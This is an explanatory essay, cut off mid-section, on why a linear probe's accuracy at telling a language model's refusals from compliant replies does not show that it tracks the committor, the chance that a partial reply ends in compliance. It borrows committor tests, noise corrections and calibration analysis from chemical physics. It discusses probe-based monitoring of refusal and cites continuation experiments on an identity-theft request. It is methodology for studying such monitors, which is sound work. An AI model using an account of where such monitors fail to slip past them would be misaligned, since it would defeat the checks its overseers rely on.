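# Why High Probe Accuracy Does Not Imply a Good Committor Coordinate

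## Probes, end states and the committor

A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input or behaviour. The committor, a concept from chemical physics, applies to a system that can end in one of two states. It is the probability that the system, started from a given intermediate state, reaches a chosen one of the two before the other. Both quantities are defined for a language model that is partway through an answer. A probe takes very little compute to run, while estimating the committor requires generating many full answers, so the probe value would be a convenient substitute. Researchers usually judge a probe by how accurately it separates cases whose outcome they already know, but high accuracy on those cases does not establish that the probe tracks the committor while the outcome is still open.

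One example covers most of them. A language model receives a request and eventually either refuses (A) or complies (B).

### Linear probes and their scores

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, known as its activations or hidden state. In the small model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines, the last token of a prompt alone yields 29 such lists of 2,048 numbers each. A linear probe turns one list h into a single number:

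r = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that r, the probe value, is high for examples of B and low for examples of A. Comparing r with a threshold, often zero, gives a label. The states whose probe value equals the threshold form the decision boundary, a flat surface (hyperplane) in the space of activations. Many probes also pass r through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which squeezes it between 0 and 1 and makes it look like a probability. The sigmoid keeps probe values in the same order, and states with equal values before it still have equal values after it.

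*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a typical refusal probe. Its training data came from 5,234 responses to prompts in seven public datasets, which cover jailbreak attempts, harmless conversation and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Another language model judged 2,728 of the responses to be refusals, so a classifier that always guessed "refusal" would be right about 52% of the time. The probe read the last layer's activations at the token that closes the model's reasoning, and it labelled 89.19% of the test cases correctly. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes, accuracy well above the baseline implies that a hyperplane separates the two classes at that layer, but does not show whether the model uses that direction.

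Accuracy depends on the threshold, but another common score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. Suppose two compliant cases have probe values 5 and 4, and two refusals have 2 and 1. With the threshold at zero, the probe labels all four as compliant, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is still 1, because both compliant cases have higher values than both refusals. Moving the threshold to 3 raises the accuracy to 100%.

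### End states and the transition region

Both scores require cases with a known label, and finished cases are the easiest to label. The *end states* are the two settled conditions that a system switches between, here having refused and having complied. *Endpoint accuracy* is the share of end states that the probe labels correctly. The *transition region* lies between the end states and consists of the states from which both outcomes are still possible.

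A chat model that answers at once has little room for a transition region, since the first words of its reply ("Sorry, I can't" or "Sure") usually show whether it will refuse or comply. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, and the outcome can stay open for much longer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) cut a chain of thought after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. An automatic judge scored every final reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, the spread of the scores fell sharply early in the reasoning, often after a single sentence. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain. The transition region can therefore last one sentence or most of the reasoning, depending on the model.

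In the same study, a small difference in wording may separate two states in this region. One prompt asked for instruction in identity theft. When the smaller model's reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", all fifteen continuations scored 0. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the fifteen averaged 0.98. A third opening, about how to "educate someone" in the crime, averaged 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.38, roughly what one would see if about one continuation in six complied fully and the others refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues had selected prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, and their full set of 1,946 also includes prompts that the models refused every time. Uncertain outcomes like these are therefore not typical of harmful requests in general, but they do occur, and they are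 the cases in which a forecast would be useful.

### The committor

The openings with averages of 0, 0.18 and 0.98 differ in how likely the model is to comply from that point on. The committor is the exact form of this idea. For a state x,

q(x) = P(the system reaches B before A, starting from x)

The committor q is 0 inside A, 1 inside B, and between 0 and 1 in the transition region. Physicists define the transition state as the set of states where q = 1/2, from which the system is equally likely to reach A or B first.

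For example, suppose a walker moves along positions numbered 0 to 10, with A at position 0 and B at position 10. If it steps left or right with equal probability, the committor at each position between A and B is the average of the committors at its two neighbours. Since the committor is 0 at A and 1 at B, it must be q = k/10 at position k, which puts the point of even odds at position 5. If the walker instead steps right with probability 0.6, the committor at position 5 rises to about 0.88 and the point of even odds moves to between positions 1 and 2, even though the positions and end states are unchanged. Jungblut and Dellago (2016), in *Pathways to self-organization*, describe the same effect for a particle that moves between two energy wells of unequal width, where the point of even odds does not coincide with the top of the barrier. Similarly, a probe's decision boundary may look halfway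 between the end states without being where the odds are even.

The concept goes back to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on whether a separated pair of ions will recombine. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (Ma and Li, 2024) recounts that Nico van Kampen generalised it in 1978 under the name "splitting probability", and that by the early 2000s it had become the general standard for analysing rare transitions in molecules, such as a protein's change of shape. *Towards a Theory of Transition Paths* (E and Vanden-Eijnden, 2006) uses it as the basis for a statistical theory of the paths between two sets A and B. Researchers simulating freezing had used the idea well before that. They took a snapshot of a liquid that contained a small crystal, restarted the simulation from it with fresh random velocities, and watched whether the crystal grew or melted. A crystal was of critical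 size if it was equally likely to do either.

### From molecules to text

To apply the definition of the committor to a language model, we have to specify what the state is, what is random, and where a run ends.

The state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt and all the text generated so far. *Target search of active particles in complex environments* (2023) notes that the committor is a function of the present state alone only if the system is Markovian, meaning that its future depends on its present state and not on how it got there. The prefix meets this condition because the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the prefix alone. The latest token would not be enough, since the word "I" may begin a refusal or a recipe.

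The randomness comes from sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a stochastic process that draws one token at a time and appends it to the text. The finished text is a trajectory whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A run ends when the model stops generating text, and a human or automatic judge then assigns the reply to A or B. Unlike a molecule, a text never returns to an earlier state, so reaching B "before A" just means reaching B "rather than A". The committor of a prefix is therefore the probability that a continuation of it ends in B.

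As with the walker, the committor of a prefix is the average of its values after each possible next step, weighted by the probability of that step. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The first has probability 0.7 and leads to a prefix with q = 0.1, and the second has probability 0.3 and leads to a prefix with q = 0.8. The committor of the current prefix is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. Along any one run, q moves up and down until it reaches 0 or 1, but its expected change at each step is zero.

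Several recent papers use this quantity under different names. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls it the prefix value function. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls it the continuation value, with a correct final answer as B. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) calls it the committor, for models that fill in masked positions step by step instead of writing from left to right.

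In practice, a prefix counts as an end state when almost all of its continuations agree. Some tolerance is needed because plain sampling gives every token some probability, so almost any unfinished reply could in principle still change outcome. A strict definition would therefore put nearly every prefix in the transition region and leave only finished replies as end states. With the tolerance, the end of the reasoning is often already an end state. When Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed a complete chain of thought from GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of its compliance scores averaged only 0.003. A probe that takes its activations at that point, as the refusal probe described earlier does, may therefore be classifying mostly settled prefixes.

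### Why the temperature belongs to the definition

A language model gives every candidate token a score, and the sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities. The main setting is the *temperature* T, which divides the scores before the conversion. Suppose the next token determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the token that starts a refusal scores one unit higher than the one that starts a compliant reply. The model then complies with probability 0.12 at T = 0.5, 0.27 at T = 1, and 0.38 at T = 2. The committor therefore changes with temperature, while the prefix, network, activations and probe value stay the same.

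At T = 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so generation is deterministic and q is 0 or 1 at every prefix, including the bare prompt. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that restarting a greedy run partway through only reproduces the original text, so agreement between such restarts is no evidence that the model committed early. In practice, measured outcomes can still vary at T = 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance across random seeds at temperature 0, compared with 12–24% at temperature 1. The likely causes of the switching at temperature 0 are rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the automatic judge.

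Other decoding settings matter in the same way. Zhou and colleagues compare decoding the same partial output with and without guidance, a technique that pushes each step towards matching the prompt. They obtain two committors for one state and treat the difference as the value of keeping the guidance on. A statement about q therefore has to include the decoding procedure. The refusal experiments in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* used temperature 0.6 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

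### Estimating the committor from rollouts

For a real model nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so one samples. A *rollout* is one continuation generated from a given state to its outcome. If n of K independent rollouts end in B, the estimate of the committor is n/K, and its standard error is

sqrt(q(1 − q)/K)

The standard error is largest at q = 0.5, which is also where the committor is of most interest. There it is 0.16 with K = 10, so an estimate of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual, and 0.05 with K = 100. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Ma and Li report that molecular simulations usually use 50 to 100 trajectories per state, a compromise between accuracy and the large amount of computation required. Subhnil and colleagues use 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix, which gives a standard error of 0.25 to 0.125 at q = 0.5.

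The formula can mislead near 0 and 1 if one substitutes the estimate for the unknown q. Fifteen refusals out of fifteen give an estimate of 0 and an apparent error of 0. But a prefix with a true committor of 0.1 would produce fifteen straight refusals about one time in five, and at the 95% level the result rules out only committors above roughly 0.18. The identity-theft opening that led to refusal every time could therefore still have a small chance of leading to compliance.

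### Two questions about a probe

The network computes its activations from the prefix, so the probe value r(x) and the committor q(x) are both functions of the same state. Endpoint accuracy and AUROC on end states measure how well r separates A from B. A separate question is whether r determines q in between, so that any two states with the same probe value also have the same committor. If it does, r is a *committor coordinate*.

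Chemical physicists have separate terms for variables that meet these two demands. For Jungblut and Dellago, an order parameter only has to distinguish between the stable states, while a reaction coordinate should also show how far the transition has advanced and what is likely to happen next. For example, the average crystalline order in a whole sample separates liquid from crystal very well. But it is a poor guide to whether a supercooled liquid is about to freeze, because a nucleus just large enough to keep growing may hardly change the average.

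A coordinate r is a committor coordinate if the committor can be written as q(x) = f(r(x)) for some function f. Because f may have any shape, r does not have to equal q or run from 0 to 1. The definition does rule out two half-written replies that have the same probe value when one goes on to comply in nine out of ten continuations and the other in one out of ten. The set of all states with one probe value is a *level set* of the probe. The committor test looks for such differences by estimating q for many states on the same level set.

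## What the committor test asks of a probe value

The committor test checks a sample of states from one level set, because the definition of a committor coordinate covers every state and nobody can check them all. Chemical physicists introduced the test in the late 1990s to judge proposed reaction coordinates. It applies to a linear probe with few changes, because it requires only a number computed from each state and a way to restart the system from that state.

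### The procedure

*p(TP|q) peak maximization* (Peters, 2010) describes the test for molecules. The steps below apply it to a probe that predicts whether a language model will refuse or comply.

1. Choose a probe value, usually the one at the decision boundary, where the probe favours neither outcome.
2. Collect many prefixes that have this probe value but otherwise vary as prefixes normally do.
3. Generate N rollouts from each prefix and record the share that ends in compliance as the estimate of its committor q.
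4. Plot a histogram of the estimates, with one entry per prefix.

*Exact Topology of Dynamic Probability Surface of an Activated Process* (2021) describes a common way to do the second step for molecules. An artificial spring in the simulation holds the chosen coordinate near its target value while everything else moves freely, and a filter then keeps only the snapshots that match the target closely. For text, one can instead run the model on a large set of prompts, compute the probe value at many points in each response, and keep the prefixes that fall in a narrow window around the chosen value. The window has to be narrow because if q rises from 0.4 to 0.6 across it, for example, even a perfect coordinate will show a spread in q with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

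In the third step, the rollouts have to use the decoding settings that the claim about the probe refers to, since the committor depends on them. Molecular simulations are similar, in that their result depends on the distribution of the random starting velocities, as Ruoff (2026) points out in *What Rate Theories Compute*. Under greedy decoding, q is always 0 or 1, so a probe could pass at a given value only if all prefixes with that value had the same outcome.

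The test is usually run at a probe value near the boundary because a narrow histogram is more informative there. If the committor has mean μ on a level set, its variance cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). At μ = 0.98, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.14, however bad the probe, so a narrow histogram close to 0 or 1 is little evidence that the probe is good. At μ = 0.5, the standard deviation can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

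### Reading the histogram

The ideal result at the decision boundary is a narrow peak at 0.5. Each sampled prefix is then about equally likely to lead to refusal or compliance, and other differences between the prefixes have little effect on the odds.

A narrow peak somewhere else, say at 0.75, means that the probe value still determines the committor on this level set, because the prefixes all have nearly the same committor, but the boundary is in the wrong place.

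In a flat histogram, prefixes with q near 0 are as common as prefixes with q near 0.5 or 1. The probe value then gives almost no information about the outcome, and some other feature of the prefix strongly influences the outcome. Jungblut and Dellago attribute this shape in molecular systems to slow drift along a coordinate that the researcher left out.

If the histogram has one peak at 0 and another at 1, nearly all of the prefixes are already committed, some to refusal and some to compliance, even though the probe places them on the boundary. For molecules, Jungblut and Dellago explain this pattern by a barrier along a neglected coordinate, with the sampled states on either side of it. For example, Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000) found in *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization* that the two angles traditionally used to describe alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, were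 not enough to describe its change of shape. The counterpart in text might be a sentence early in the reasoning that has settled the outcome but doesn't affect the probe value.

The committor test requires the full histogram because histograms with very different shapes can have the same mean. As Ma and Li note, a flat distribution of committors has a mean of 0.5, and so does one with half its states at 0 and half at 1. A mean of 0.5 is almost guaranteed at some probe value. Any probe that separates the end states has an average committor near 0 at one end of its range and near 1 at the other. If the average changes continuously in between, it must pass through 0.5, whether or not the probe is related to the committor in the transition region. The mean is still useful for choosing which probe value to test. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation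 in Ni3Al* (2020) takes states where the average committor is 0.5 as candidates for the transition state, then examines their full committor distribution.

The test also has to consider the width of the committor histogram, not just where it peaks. In *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism* (2025), a coordinate passes if the histogram of 100 configurations peaks at about 0.5. A coordinate whose true committors follow the density 6q(1 − q), a broad arch centered at 0.5, would pass even though almost a third of its states have committors below 0.25 or above 0.75. Measuring the width requires accounting for sampling noise first.

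### Correcting for sampling noise

Because rollouts are random, the estimates would differ even if every prefix had a committor of exactly 0.5. The histogram of estimates is therefore wider than the distribution of true committors, unless every true committor is 0 or 1.

For a prefix with committor q, the variance of the estimate is the square of its standard error, q(1 − q)/N. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the true committors on the level set, and σ_H the standard deviation of the histogram. The noise does not shift the mean. The variance of the histogram is the variance of the true committors plus the average variance of the noise:

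σ_H² = σ² + E[q(1 − q)]/N

Here E stands for the average over the level set. Since the average of q² is σ² + μ², the average of q(1 − q) is μ(1 − μ) − σ². Substituting this gives

σ_H² = σ²(1 − 1/N) + μ(1 − μ)/N

and solving for the true variance gives the form in which Peters states the correction:

σ² = (Nσ_H² − μ(1 − μ))/(N − 1)

The table gives σ_H for three level sets that all have a mean committor of 0.5.

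| True committors on the level set | σ | σ_H with N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 (perfect coordinate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Half at 0 and half at 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 20 rollouts per prefix, a perfect coordinate gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, a flat distribution 0.30, and an all-or-nothing distribution 0.50, which are easy to tell apart. With four rollouts, the first two are much closer together. With a single rollout, all three look the same, because each estimate is either 0 or 1 and the histogram contains no information beyond its mean.

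Real results usually lie between the cases in the table. Suppose 20 rollouts per prefix give a histogram with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.20. The true variance is then (20 × 0.04 − 0.25)/19 ≈ 0.029, so σ is about 0.17. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (Leitold, Mundy and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler correction, which subtracts μ(1 − μ)/N from σ_H² and leaves out the factor 1 − 1/N. This hardly matters for large N, but with four rollouts per state it would give a σ of 0.25 for the flat distribution, whose true σ is 0.29, and make the coordinate look better than it is.

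How small σ should be is a matter of judgement. Peters models the committors with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. He suggests 0.15 as a minimal standard at the boundary because a bell-like peak around 0.5 starts to appear when σ falls below that value. This standard is lenient, since about one state in ten has a committor outside the range from 0.25 to 0.75 when σ = 0.15.

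The correction also reduces the number of trajectories the test needs. The original test required estimates precise enough that their noise could be ignored. Peters and Trout (2006) give figures of around 100 trajectories per estimate and hundreds of estimates per histogram, or tens of thousands of trajectories in total. *Committor functions via tensor networks* (2021) uses estimates for 5,000 states. It compares the histogram with a normal curve of mean 1/2 and variance 1/400, which is the noise that 100 trajectories per state would produce if every committor were exactly 0.5. According to Peters, the corrected version typically needs less than a tenth of the trajectories of a standard analysis, because it only has to determine the distribution's mean and width.

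In *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, Minh and Sarupria (2026) tested a coordinate for the crystallisation of salt from water by running 20 trajectories from each of 100 configurations with estimated committors between 0.45 and 0.55. The histograms had strong peaks around 0.5. A test of this size, 2,000 runs, can easily rule out a flat or two-peaked distribution, but it cannot show that σ is exactly zero, because the standard deviation of 100 noisy estimates is itself uncertain. A true σ of about 0.06 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

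### A misplaced boundary and a wrong coordinate

A probe can fail the test at its decision boundary because the boundary is in the wrong place or because the probe value does not determine the committor, and these two problems have different remedies.

Suppose the histogram at the boundary has a narrow peak at 0.75. The probe then labels prefixes just below the boundary as refusals, although nearly three quarters of their continuations comply. This can be corrected without changing the probe's weights, by repeating the test at lower probe values until the peak is at 0.5 and moving the threshold to that probe value.

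If prefixes at the boundary have committors ranging from 0 to 1, moving the threshold will not separate them. It only puts a different mixed set of prefixes at the boundary. Rescaling the probe value also fails, because prefixes with equal values will still have equal values. Separating them requires different probe weights or information that the probe does not yet use.

Evans, Cameron and Tiwary (2022) give an example of a misplaced peak in *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps*. They studied a cluster of seven particles in a plane that rearranges itself from a trapezoid into a hexagon, and described its shape with two numbers. A diffusion map estimates the committor from a cloud of sampled states by linking each state to its neighbours. The standard version assumes that random motion is equally strong everywhere and in all directions. This is not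 true of the cluster, so they developed a version that accounts for the differences by measuring distances with the Mahalanobis kernel.

The two methods placed the q = 0.5 level set, where the odds are even, on opposite sides of a region where the cluster tends to get trapped during the transition. To find out which was right, Evans and colleagues sampled 1,000 points on each level set and ran 200 trajectories from each point. The histogram of estimated committor values peaked at 0.5 for the Mahalanobis version and at 0.75 for the standard version.

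Evans and colleagues call the standard result qualitatively wrong, which is fair for a method meant to compute the committor itself. The same result would be less serious for a probe, whose value does not have to equal q. If the peak at 0.75 were as narrow as the noise allows, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 200 trajectories, the states on that level set would have nearly the same committor, and the probe would need only a new threshold. If the peak were much wider, a new threshold would correct the average committor but not the spread among states.

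### Calibration

Many probe users run a check that sounds similar to the committor test. They take the sigmoid of the probe value as a score s and check whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that among cases with score s, a fraction s turn out positive. For example, 70% of the prefixes with a score of 0.7 should end in compliance.

Calibration concerns only the average outcome at each score. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for cancer risk. Of the people it gives a risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, so it is calibrated at that score. But half of these people could belong to a group in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to a group in which only 20% do. The average would still be 60%, but the score would be wrong for every person in both groups.

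On every level set, calibration requires the histogram's mean μ to equal the score, while a committor coordinate requires the histogram's width σ to be zero. A probe can have either property without the other. A committor coordinate with a poorly chosen sigmoid is miscalibrated, but replacing the sigmoid with a better curve fixes this. Changing the curve cannot fix a calibrated probe with a large σ, because it cannot separate prefixes that share a probe value.

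#### The three parts of the Brier score

The *Brier score* puts both properties into one equation. It is the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome Y, where Y is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, so lower is better. Let c be the average committor of all states that share a probe value. One can write the difference s − Y as (s − c) + (c − q) + (q − Y). When one squares this and takes the average, the cross terms vanish, because q averages to c on each level set and Y averages to q for each state. What remains is

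E[(s − Y)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[Var(q|r)] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term on the right is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated probe. The last term is irreducible noise. As long as the model samples its replies at random, even someone who knew q exactly could not predict every outcome. The middle term is the *grouping loss*, the variance of the committor among states with the same probe value, averaged over all probe values. On a single level set this variance is σ², so the committor test measures one level set's contribution to the grouping loss.

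One cannot determine the grouping loss from the Brier score alone. Suppose a calibrated probe gives a score of 0.5 to a set of prefixes. If half of them have a committor of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the grouping loss on this set is 0.16 and the irreducible noise is 0.09. If they all have a committor of 0.5, the grouping loss is 0 and the noise is 0.25. The total is 0.25 in both cases. A normal test set contains one outcome per prefix (the N = 1 column of the table), so one cannot tell a set of undecided prefixes from a mixture of nearly decided ones.

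#### Calibrated, as accurate as possible, and wrong everywhere

A probe can be calibrated and highly accurate without being close to the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show this with a classifier that has only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7. The following numbers reproduce their argument.

| Score | True probabilities in the group | Average | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
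| 0.2 | half 0.05, half 0.35 | 0.2 | refuses |
| 0.7 | half 0.55, half 0.85 | 0.7 | complies |

The classifier is calibrated, because each score equals the average probability in its group. No classifier could be more accurate, even one that used the true probabilities, because the score is always on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, so the classifier always predicts the more likely outcome. If the two groups are equally large, it is right 75% of the time. Yet its score differs from the true probability by 0.15 for every state.

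Perez-Lebel and colleagues add that the probabilities in a group can vary freely without reducing accuracy, provided they stay on the same side of the threshold as the score. A state that is nearly certain to lead to compliance can therefore have the same score as one that is barely more likely to lead to compliance than to refusal. This does no harm when a decision depends only on which outcome is more likely, but it matters when someone wants to use the score as a forecast, for example to pick out the prefixes whose outcome is still undecided.

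#### Measuring the grouping loss

With one outcome per case, Perez-Lebel and colleagues can still set a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the cases that share a score into regions according to their other features and compare the average outcomes. If the cases with a score of 0.7 fall into two equal regions with averages of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance of the true probabilities at this score is at least 0.01. This is only a lower bound because the method doesn't measure variation inside each region. They also show that sorting continuous scores into bins inflates the grouping loss, and they subtract an estimate of this inflation. A window of probe values that is too wide has the same effect.

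Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and computed a confidence score for each answer from its consistency with other answers to the same question. Overall, the scores were close to the actual share of correct answers. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The study shows that the errors of different groups can cancel out in a real model's confidence scores, though it does not test a committor, because these scores rate finished answers.

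The estimated grouping loss in that experiment was only 0.002, compared with a total Brier score of 0.11, but errors in some cases can still be large when the average is this small. This is a greater concern for a probe on a model's activations, because settled states may far outnumber undecided ones. Suppose 95% of prefixes are settled and the probe scores them correctly, while the other 5% lie on its decision boundary, where half have a committor of 0 and half have a committor of 1. The total grouping loss is then 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, which looks negligible, although the probe value does not help predict the outcome at the boundary. The committor test avoids this problem because it uses only states at the boundary.

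Rollouts also remove the need for a lower bound. In most applications of classifiers, each case has one outcome that can't be repeated, such as whether a patient has cancer. A language model can continue the same prefix repeatedly, which provides several outcomes per case. The noise correction then gives an estimate of σ² that includes the differences between individual prefixes.

### Limits of the test

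Passing the committor test at one probe value does not show that the probe would pass at others. Peters remarks that most studies test only the level set where the committor q should be 1/2, and he describes a case where this is misleading. Methane molecules in a gas hydrate, an ice-like solid, hop from one cage of water molecules to the next. Because the system is symmetric, a straight and a curved coordinate for this motion have exactly the same level set at q = 1/2, so a test there could not distinguish them. Only the curved one follows the molecule's path earlier and later, where q is about 0.3 and 0.7, and calculations with the straight one gave results that depended on the direction of travel. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* therefore requires a single sharp peak in the committor distribution at every value of the coordinate.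 For a probe, this means repeating the test at several values, including some where the expected committor is far from 0.5.

The result also depends on how the states are sampled. Suppose a probe gives the same value to two kinds of prefix, one with a committor of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. If the sample contains equal numbers of both, the mean committor is 0.5 and σ is 0.30. If nine in ten are of the first kind, the mean is 0.26 and σ falls to 0.18. If the prompts all come from one narrow topic, the second kind may be missing, and the probe passes with σ = 0. A wide spread therefore proves that the probe value does not determine the committor, but a narrow one supports the probe only for the population the states came from.

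Researchers can check this by collecting the states in more than one way. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) tests the distance between two ions as a coordinate for their separation. The paper first used states from simulations with an artificial force that keeps the system near the chosen distance. It then ran 100 simulations without the force and saved all 2,706 states that came close to that distance. Because successive snapshots are nearly identical, it kept only 581 that were at least a picosecond apart and ran 500 trajectories from each. The two sets of states gave committor distributions with the same shape. Prefixes from neighbouring points of one response are also nearly identical, so a test on a language model should take them from many different responses and prompts.

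Errors in judging the outcomes can make a probe look better than it is. If an automatic judge mislabels one reply in ten at random, a true committor of 0 appears as 0.1 and a true committor of 1 as 0.9. Differences between prefixes shrink by a fifth, so a true σ of 0.30 appears as 0.24. More rollouts do not help, because the noise correction accounts for sampling noise but not for labeling errors.

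Some rollouts may reach neither outcome. *All Paths All at Once* (2026), a study of methods for finding reaction pathways, reports that between 14 and 20 of every 20 test trajectories for alanine dipeptide had reached neither end state when their time ran out. It concludes that these trajectories can't simply be left out, because nobody knows where they would have ended. Language models produce similar cases when a response reaches the length limit before the final answer. If 9 of 20 rollouts comply, 3 refuse and 8 are unfinished, dropping the unfinished ones gives an estimate of 0.75, but the share of compliant rollouts could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85, depending on how those eight would have ended.

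## Why accuracy on end states cannot settle the matter

Even 100% accuracy on an unlimited number of end states does not guarantee that a probe will pass the committor test. Measuring endpoint accuracy takes one pass over a labelled test set, while the committor test takes hundreds or thousands of rollouts at each probe value. Those rollouts are still needed because no level of endpoint accuracy can replace them.

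### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. Endpoint accuracy depends only on the probe and on the distribution of states within A and within B.
2. The committor of a state between A and B depends on the dynamics there, meaning the probabilities with which the system moves from one intermediate state to the next.
3. The dynamics between A and B can change while the distribution of states within A and within B stays the same.

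Two systems can therefore have different committors even if each possible probe has the same endpoint accuracy in both. A probe may then be a committor coordinate in only one of them, despite being equally accurate in both.

The claim about accuracy follows from the definition. If a share π of the test set belongs to B and the threshold is t, then

accuracy = π·P(r > t | B) + (1 − π)·P(r ≤ t | A)

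Both probabilities describe only settled cases, as does any other score computed from end states, such as the AUROC, the Brier score or the average distance from the decision boundary. The formula does not require r to be a weighted sum, so the argument also applies to classifiers more powerful than a linear probe.

The claim about the committor follows because its value is the average of its values after each possible next step. *An Introduction To Langer's Theory* (2022), a set of notes on how fast molecules cross energy barriers, gives the version for continuous motion. Between the end states, the committor satisfies Lq = 0, where the generator L turns any quantity into its expected rate of change under the dynamics. The end states contribute only the boundary values, q = 0 in A and q = 1 in B, and everything else comes from the dynamics between them, which L describes.

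Changing the sampling temperature changes a language model's dynamics without changing its activations on a given prefix, even though the same network computes both the activations and the next-token probabilities. Suppose a probe gives the same value to two prefixes, X and Y. From X, the next token alone determines the outcome, and refusal and compliance are equally likely. From Y, the model complies only if it picks the compliant one of two tokens twice in a row, each time with probability 0.71. At T = 1, both prefixes have a committor of 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of each choice. X keeps its committor of 0.5, but the probability of picking each compliant token after Y rises to 0.85, so the committor of Y rises to 0.73.

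These two prefixes are consistent with the probe being a committor coordinate at T = 1, but they show that it isn't one at T = 0.5. The endpoint accuracy is the same at both temperatures, because the finished replies in a fixed test set keep their labels and activations.

### The same energy surface with different dynamics

In physics, researchers can change a system's dynamics without changing its distribution of states. A system in thermal equilibrium visits each state with a frequency that depends only on the state's energy and the temperature. The speed at which it moves depends on the diffusion constants, which measure how fast random collisions carry the system along each direction.

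In *Predicting reaction coordinates in energy landscapes with diffusion anisotropy*, Tiwary and Berne (2017) studied simple systems with two variables, x and y, and looked for the best coordinate of the form x·cos θ + y·sin θ. This has the same form as a linear probe with two weights. On one energy surface with two wells, they found the best angle θ for different ratios of diffusion along y to diffusion along x.

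| Diffusion along y relative to x | Best angle θ | Weight on x | Weight on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70° | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 32° | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 5° | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The slow variable gets most of the weight in the best coordinate because it slows the transition. The energy surface is the same in all three rows, so the distributions of states in the two wells are also the same. Any classifier that separates the wells therefore has the same accuracy in each row, even though the direction of the best coordinate changes by 65 degrees.

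The result also applies beyond the end states. The energy surface fixes how often the system visits every state, including those between the wells, so even a complete record of which intermediate states occur, and how often, would not determine the best coordinate. We would also need to know where the system tends to go from those states.

Tiwary and Berne define the best coordinate by how clearly it separates slow transitions from fast motion within the wells, not by the committor. For this surface, however, their angles agreed closely with a calculation from the diffusion constants and the curvature of the surface at its saddle point, the lowest pass between the wells. *An Introduction To Langer's Theory* shows that the same two quantities determine the committor's level sets near a saddle.

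The dynamics do not always matter this much. On another surface with two wells, the best angle stayed at 90° for all three ratios. One of the two variables pointed along the direction in which the energy falls away from the saddle, so speeding it up or slowing it down did not change the direction of the best coordinate. In such a system, a probe that depends only on end states could be right for every ratio, but we could not tell from its accuracy that we had such a system.

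### Linear discriminant analysis

The standard recipe for a linear classifier, linear discriminant analysis, makes the dependence on end states explicit. It picks the direction along which the two classes lie furthest apart relative to their spread:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations in the two end states. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies within an end state and which activations vary together. The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor".

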